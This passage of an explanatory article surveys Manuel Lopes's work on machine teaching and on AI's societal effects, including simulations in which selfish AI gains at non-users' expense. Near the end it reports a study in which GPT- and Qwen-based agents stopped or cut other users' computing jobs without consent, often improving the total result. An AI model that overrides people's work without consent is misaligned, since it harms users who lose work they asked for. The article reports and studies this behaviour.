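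The other algorithm, RiARiT ("Right Activity at the Right Time"), needs more information from the teacher, who must provide a table showing how much of each of seven skills an exercise requires. If a child solves an exercise that requires more of a skill than the algorithm estimates the child has, the algorithm raises its estimate and counts the gap as progress.

The 2015 version of the paper reports a study of 400 children in 11 schools around Bordeaux. The researchers split each class into four groups. One group did not use the software, and the other three used it for 40 minutes. ZPDES chose the exercises for one group, RiARiT chose them for another, and the third followed a fixed sequence that an expert had designed and earlier studies had validated. All the children took a test a few days before and after the sessions.

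Among software users who started at the lowest levels, about 65% moved up at buying one object, 40% at buying two and 20% at giving change. In the group without the software, about 15% moved up. This is good evidence that practising with the game helps, but the published test results pool the three software groups, so they do not show which way of choosing exercises is best.

Clement and colleagues compared the algorithms only by the levels children reached in the game. In the hardest type of exercise, giving change for two objects, the average level was 1.05 with ZPDES, 0.70 with RiARiT and 0.14 with the expert's sequence. In the easiest, buying one object, the order was reversed. No child using ZPDES completed the top level, compared with 75% of those following the expert's sequence. These figures partly reflect which levels each program offered, since a child cannot reach a level that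 never comes up. The tests also left out giving change for two objects, because it is not on the curriculum at that age. The study therefore does not show that the bandit algorithms taught children more than the expert's sequence did.

In simulations where every virtual student could learn from every exercise, RiARiT beat the expert's sequence and ZPDES did about as well as the expert's sequence. When some students could not use certain exercises, as a child who cannot yet read cannot use written prices, both algorithms beat the expert's sequence. RiARiT did best in simulation but ZPDES did better in the schools, perhaps because a single table of skills does not fit every child. According to *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024), Mu and colleagues extended ZPDES in 2017 with a way to find each student's starting level and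 in 2018 with a model of forgetting.

### When the teacher has the wrong model

KidLearn had to spend some of a child's time finding out which exercises worked. Machine teaching avoids this by assuming a model of the learner, but the model may be wrong. In 2018, Melo, Guerra and Lopes, in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, calculated what such an error costs in a very simple case, a learner estimating an average. It starts from a guess $\mu_0$, and after $n$ examples its estimate is

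$$\mu_n = \frac{\tau_0\mu_0 + \tau\sum_i x_i}{\tau_0 + n\tau}$$

where $\tau_0$ is the weight of the first guess and $\tau$ the weight of each example.

Suppose the average rent in a city is \$1,000, the learner's first guess is \$600, and the guess counts as much as one example. A teacher who knows this can show a rent of \$1,400, and the learner will average the two and get \$1,000. But if the learner's guess was really \$800, the same example moves the estimate to \$1,100. The teacher, believing the learner has reached the right answer, keeps showing \$1,000, so the error shrinks slowly and is still \$20 after nine examples in all. A teacher who misjudges the weight of the first guess has the same problem.

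The teacher can fix this by asking for the learner's estimate. If it had asked after the first example, the learner would have answered \$1,100. The teacher could then have shown \$800, which brings the average of the guess and the two examples to \$1,000. Melo and colleagues also allowed for noisy answers. In their simulation, a teacher that asked before each example achieved as much with four examples as one that did not ask achieved with 20.

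They tested this on 62 engineering students, who had to work out the average rent of a one-bedroom flat in an unnamed American city. In each round, a student made a guess and then saw a supposedly real rent. One group saw rents chosen in response to their latest guess, and another saw random rents. For a third group, the program estimated each student's starting point from the first three guesses and ignored the rest. The responsive method gave significantly smaller errors after both eight and 30 rounds. The method that ignored later guesses gave results closer to those of random examples than to those of the responsive method. The experiment measured guesses during the task, so it does not show what the students remembered afterwards.

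Carla Guerra took this further in the doctoral thesis she wrote under Melo and Lopes, *Interactive machine teaching with unknown human learners* (Guerra de Azevedo, 2024). In tasks where people sort things into categories, learners tell her program how important they think each feature is. The program uses their answers to estimate which examples they have already seen, then picks new ones to reduce their expected future errors. In tests with people on food literacy and breast cancer images, it taught faster than the alternatives.

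The learner can also tell the teacher what it has learned. In the conference paper *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (May 2027), Mirenzi and Admoni studied robots with several teachers who do not see each other's lessons. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot had learned needed about half as many rounds as a robot that asked its own questions. Four teachers taking turns without this knowledge lost part of that advantage.

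Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot to lay a table, taking turns with a computer teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot learned the arrangement better when it showed people something it had learned that they probably did not know about, but the effect was small (0.30 standard deviations compared with showing nothing, and 0.24 compared with showing its average belief). During people's own turns alone, the robot still improved more with these messages than when it showed nothing, but not significantly more than when it showed its average belief.

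### One lesson for a whole class

A teacher in front of a class cannot tailor every example to one student. In 2017, Zhu, Liu and Lopes, in *No Learner Left Behind*, calculated how many examples a shared lesson needs if even the worst-placed student must end up close enough to the right answer. For students who estimate an average as above, and who all give the same weight to their first guess, the number depends on how far apart those guesses are. The number of students does not matter. If $s$ is the distance between the lowest and highest guess and $e$ is the largest acceptable error, the lesson needs

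$$n = \left(\frac{s}{2e} - 1\right)\frac{\tau_0}{\tau}$$

examples, rounded up, with a minimum of one unless everyone is already close enough.

Suppose first guesses about the rent range from \$600 to \$1,400, an error of \$50 is acceptable, and a first guess counts as much as one example. Teaching the whole class together then takes seven examples. Splitting it into four sections, each covering a \$200 range of guesses, takes only four, one per section. Teaching 30 students one by one could take up to 30 examples. Individual teaching therefore does not always require the fewest examples. *Interactive Teaching with Groups of Unknown Bayesian Learners* (Guerra, Melo and Lopes, 2021) extends the work on asking questions from single learners to groups. Guerra's thesis compares teaching the class as a whole with dividing it by what students already believe.

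Lopes and Melo (2019) showed in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* that when learners must infer a goal from actions, a longer lesson cannot always make up for differences between them, as it can with averages. In their example, one action leads towards a reward of 2 and another to a reward of 1. One learner can always carry out the first action and should choose it. Another fails at it so often that it is better off with the smaller reward. Each learner assumes that the action it sees is the best one for itself, so whichever action the teacher demonstrates, the learner that should choose the other one gets the wrong idea of the rewards. If the teacher demonstrates neither, both may conclude that the choice does not matter.

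In general, two such learners need different demonstrations whenever they must act differently to reach the same goal. Lopes and Melo proposed an algorithm to find demonstrations that work for everyone in a mixed class, but the teacher must know exactly what each learner can do.

### Letting students ask

*A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025, since revised), which Lopes co-wrote, dropped that requirement and combined teaching with active learning. The model is a simulation based on the game *Guess Who?*. The teacher has a target in mind, and the students must identify it among about 145 candidates from 15 yes-or-no features. There are three types of student, each unable to see five of the features. The teacher works with three groups of 30 students, each with about 90% of one type, and at first does not know which features a group can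 see.

Balzan and colleagues compared five modes of interaction:

- **Active teaching:** the teacher announces the most informative feature, and a randomly chosen student reports whether they could see it.
- **Adaptive teaching:** the teacher also remembers these reports from one target to the next and estimates which features each group can see.
- **Active learning:** the students ask about features and the teacher answers.
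- **Turn-based interaction:** the teacher leads, and a student asks a question when an announced feature turns out to be invisible or the teacher stops too early.
- **Full co-adaptation:** turn-based interaction with an adaptive teacher.

They ran the simulation 100 times. The table shows the results for the three groups after the teacher had already taught 40 targets.

| Mode | Students who found the target | Cases in which the whole group did | Average steps in those cases |
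|---|---|---|---|
| Active teaching | 80.7% | 72 of 300 | 8.57 |
| Adaptive teaching | 91.0% | 40 of 300 | 6.10 |
| Active learning | 100% | 300 of 300 | 10.07 |
| Turn-based interaction | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.72 |
| Full co-adaptation | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.12 |

The adaptive teacher had a higher average but failed most of the minority. As it learned what most of a group could see, it increasingly chose examples for the majority, and it stopped once it estimated that the group had the answer. By then, 99% of the majority found the target but only 14% of the minority did. The whole group succeeded in only 40 cases, down from 102.

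Letting students ask questions fixed this, but so did making the teacher announce the remaining features instead of stopping. With the second change, every student succeeded. This was guaranteed because the researchers had removed any candidates that a type of student could not tell apart. Full co-adaptation was faster, taking 9.12 steps compared with almost 12. Part of that gap may exist because students asked about the most informative feature, while the teacher who kept going announced the rest in a fixed order. The teacher's experience helped only modestly. Full co-adaptation took 10.03 steps with a new teacher, 8.83 after 20 targets and 9.12 after 40.

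Balzan and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept that has not been tested in classrooms. Its simulated students never misunderstand an answer, lose interest or talk to each other, and they differ only in which features they can see. Success for all of them does not show that the teaching is fair, because the researchers did not measure whether some types of student had to ask more of the questions.

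## What have Lopes and his co-authors argued about AI and society?

Most of Lopes's research is about how a machine can learn what one person wants. In *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (2020), Pedro Fernandes, Francisco Santos and Lopes, colleagues at IST and INESC-ID, argued that an AI system can know its user's values perfectly and still harm people who do not use it, because its user may gain at their expense. They use the term "societal value alignment" for the task of making AI good for its users without this harm. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung argued along similar lines in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) that researchers should assess whole systems of people and software, not only individual products.

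Lopes's recorded views on AI and society come from co-authored papers, and no interview or signed statement of his is known. The *Manuel Lopes* bibliography has only two titles about AI's effects on society, this paper and a conference paper on how AI spreads through social networks. He was at least closely involved in this paper, since he is the corresponding author of the journal version by Fernandes, Santos and Lopes.

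In their conference paper *Adoption Dynamics and Societal Impact of AI Systems in Complex Networks*, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) treat AI as an asset that helps its owner make better decisions, a more pragmatic view than the all-knowing superintelligent beings they also mention. Their examples of such assets, as of February 2020, were self-driving vehicles and automatic trading programs.

### A society of small games

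In the simulations, individuals meet in pairs and play a game. Each player has four possible actions, and every combination of actions has a payoff for each of them. The conference paper gives the payoffs as

$$u_1 = R + 0.2\,z_1|R| \qquad u_2 = -R + 0.2\,z_2|R|$$

where $R$ is a random number between −3 and 3, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 2. So one player gains roughly what the other loses, and both get a small bonus.

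Some individuals leave their decisions to an AI system. The others, called humans in the model, decide for themselves. They reason well but misjudge the payoffs by about 1.7 on average, which is more than the average size of $R$ (1.5). The AI sees the true payoffs and can predict what a human will do. Individuals tend to copy the decision method of those with higher total winnings, so successful types spread. Humans can't switch to AI if their winnings fall below a threshold, which represents the price of adopting it.

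Fernandes and his co-authors compared four types of AI. The Nash type looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither player would gain by switching alone. Humans also look for a Nash equilibrium, but they use their inaccurate payoffs. The selfish type predicts the human's action and picks the reply with the highest payoff for its user, while the utilitarian type picks the reply with the highest total payoff for both players.

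The "human-conscious" type adds up what its human opponents have won against it and what they would have won against another human. If they have done at least as well as they would have against a human, it looks for a reply that gives its user a gain. Otherwise, it looks for one that gives the human opponent a gain. If several replies qualify, it chooses the one with the highest total, and if none does, it acts like the utilitarian type.

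The conference paper illustrates the setting with a game of two actions each. Suppose the human chooses the row and the AI the column, with the human's payoff first in each pair. The true payoffs are on the left and the human's view of them on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}(0,0) & (-3,1)\\ (1,-5) & (-1,-1)\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}(0,-1) & (-1,3)\\ (0,-6) & (-2,1)\end{pmatrix}$$

In the game on the right, the second column is better for the opponent in both rows, so the human expects it and picks the first row to lose 1 instead of 2. The AI predicts this and can choose between (0, 0) and (−3, 1). The selfish type chooses (−3, 1), and the utilitarian type chooses (0, 0). The human-conscious type chooses (−3, 1) if its account allows, because only that option gives its user a gain. If it owes humans something, it makes the utilitarian choice, because neither option gives the human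 a gain. The human-conscious type protects humans on average, but a particular human can still lose to it.

With the true payoffs, the human would have chosen the second row, and the selfish AI's best reply would have left both players at −1. The human's poor information lowers the human's payoff by two points and raises that of the AI's user by two. But another human who saw the same inaccurate numbers would also have picked the second column, so this single game does not show that an AI opponent is worse than a human one. The game is also only an illustration, because the payoff formula could never produce an outcome in which both players lose.

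### Who gains and who loses

*Norms for Beneficial A.I.* found that when all four types were available and nobody regulated them, 54% of the population ended up with selfish AI. Their average wealth was 370, while everyone else averaged −104. The overall average was 149 without AI and, weighting the two groups by size, about 152 with it. AI therefore made the society only 2% richer, and almost all of the adopters' gain came from the people without AI.

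Inequality also rose sharply. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth, went from 0.17 to about 0.88. If 54% of a population shared everything equally and the others had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.46. It is higher here because many people have negative wealth, which can even push the coefficient above 1, so the average wealth of each group is a better guide to what happened.

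The utilitarian type of AI accepts a loss for its own user whenever the other player gains more. Everyone would have been best off if everyone had adopted it, but it did not spread, because humans and other AI systems could exploit it at its user's expense.

The human-conscious type did much better when it was the only AI available. Adoption settled near 40%, with an average wealth of 168 for adopters and 172 for non-adopters. Both groups were better off than in the world without AI, and the society as a whole was about 14% richer. Adoption probably stopped there because adopters no longer had any advantage for others to copy. This outcome needs protection for the same reason, since people will copy the users of selfish AI if it is available and makes them richer.

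Fernandes, Santos and Lopes concluded that regulation should require AI systems to be human-conscious, and should also require proof that a system will keep behaving well as it improves itself. The AI in their simulations always has perfect information and never improves, so the second requirement does not follow from their results.

It is unclear who would push for such rules. According to the abstract of *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, non-adopters will call for strong regulation if adopters gain at their expense. The conference paper describes the winners as a minority who gain at the expense of the majority, and about 30% adopt selfish AI in its own simulations. The losers in that society could outvote the winners. If 54% adopt selfish AI, however, most people profit from it, and a majority vote might protect it. The model doesn't include politics, so it can't settle the question.

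The proposed rule also requires the AI to have more information. A selfish system needs only its own user's preferences and a prediction of what the other person will do. A human-conscious system also needs to estimate how much the other person gains or loses, even if it has never encountered them before, and how they would have fared against a human. The model gives the AI this information, but Lopes's work on learning goals from behaviour shows that it is hard to get even for one person who is trying to teach the machine.

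### Can people avoid selfish AI?

In *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, everyone plays against everyone else. In real life, though, a company that feels exploited by a supplier can buy from another. The conference paper therefore places 1,000 individuals in a network where most have few links and a few have many. They play only against those they are linked to, and in some simulations they can replace a partner with someone chosen at random. Half of the individuals start with AI, divided equally among the four types.

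The table gives the average wealth of each group at the end. The numbers are smaller than before because each individual has only about four partners.

| Society | Humans | Selfish AI | Utilitarian AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.39 | – | – | 1.39 |
| Fixed links, AI has a price | −0.31 | 5.01 | – | 1.24 |
| Fixed links, AI is free | – | 1.38 | – | 1.38 |
| Individuals drop harmful links | −0.10 | 0.25 | 10.24 | 2.71 |
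| They also drop neutral links | 0 | 0 | 11.70 | 3.11 |
| Only utilitarian AI | – | – | 3.05 | 3.05 |

With fixed links, the network changed little. About 30% adopted selfish AI and the rest remained human. The average human was too poor to adopt AI and so could not catch up.

Making AI free removed that barrier, and everyone adopted it, with about 77% choosing the selfish type. The average was 1.38, almost the same as with no AI. In this model, selfish AI is valuable only while other people don't have it. Subsidising access would therefore end the harm to non-adopters, but nobody would be better off than before AI arrived.

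Letting people change partners had little benefit unless they did so very often. When at least 99% of simulation steps were chances to change partners and the rest were chances to copy someone, the utilitarian and human-conscious types survived. Each of the four AI types ended up with roughly a quarter of the population, and only about 1% remained human.

This was still not a good outcome for most people. Utilitarian AI users cut their links to everyone except each other and ended up with about 14 links each, while the other groups averaged less than one. If individuals dropped neutral links as well as harmful ones, only the utilitarian users had any links left. The society was more than twice as rich as one without AI, but about a quarter of its members held nearly all the wealth.

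In the model, the utilitarian type considers the other player's interests only once a game has begun, and it chooses its partners by its user's interests alone. This explains a result that sounds paradoxical for a utilitarian, who is supposed to care about everyone. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for changing partners were strictly selfish and suggest testing others. They also point out that the number of links was fixed and that an individual who had lost every link could not rejoin. Allowing new links might reduce the inequality.

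Lopes and his co-authors found no equilibrium without regulation that was good for both adopters and non-adopters, though they added that one might exist under other conditions. They mention competition law as an existing protection for consumers. It keeps people free to change suppliers, but in their model that freedom was not enough to produce such an equilibrium.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

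The harm to non-adopters is nearly built into the games. Almost everything one player wins comes from the other, so a better-informed player who looks after only one side will nearly always hurt the other. Many uses of AI are different. Someone who uses it to translate a letter or find a fault in a boiler takes nothing from other people. The model better fits trading, bargaining, or competing for a flat or a job, where similar harm to non-adopters is plausible.

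Humans in the model are also unusually weak. Their information is so poor that they win about 0.35 per game against each other, compared with 0.30 if both players chose at random. Fernandes and his co-authors varied the quality of human information over a wide range and got the same overall pattern. This helps answer the objection, but even a human with nearly perfect information would face an opponent that knows their move in advance.

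Each game also consists of a single move. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish someone who cheats them, and may keep their promises because they will need each other again. Changing partners captures part of this, but the model leaves out threats, promises, agreements and groups of humans who act together.

The model also assumes that AI systems deal with each other competently. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this with current language models. In one of their four settings, four to 16 researchers share a budget for overnight computing jobs that is too small for everyone. The team compared one agent serving all the researchers with separate agents, one for each researcher, that could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the separate agents 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the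 figures were 32% and 12%.

Selfishness was not the main reason. In larger groups, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. In another setting, where agents placed group orders, the agent that completed the order often had not yet read another user's request. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%.

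One finding is more relevant to Lopes's concern. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had a better overall result than runs of the same scenario without it. A rule that only maximised the total would therefore have favoured the interference, even though some users lost work they had asked for.

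These experiments by Paliskara and colleagues do not test the main claim of *Norms for Beneficial A.I.*, because every user had an agent. They show a different way that well-meant individual AI can go wrong. Agents that each try to help their own user can waste much of what they share, whereas in the Lisbon model two selfish systems that meet do no worse together than two humans would.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) start from nearly the same premise as Lopes and his co-authors, that aligning AI with its user or operator does not guarantee good results for society. They want to go beyond rules for AI systems and align institutions too, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will also serve the company's bad incentives. In their example, a user wants meaningful connection, a platform measures this as daily active users, and the market responds only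 to quarterly revenue.

They also object to the kind of mathematics the Lisbon model uses. A utility function gives each outcome a number but does not record why someone prefers it, so a considered choice looks the same as an addiction or a response to social pressure. Many people also decide by asking what would happen if everyone acted as they do, which is hard to express as individual gain. The humans in the Lisbon model instead play for their own payoff and copy whoever is richer.

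This objection weakens the model more as a description of people than as a warning about AI. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes assumed that the machine had exactly the right numbers for everyone, and the selfish type still did harm. Replacing those numbers with a richer account of what people value would not prevent that harm if the system was built to serve only its owner. Edelman and colleagues describe their own alternative as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.
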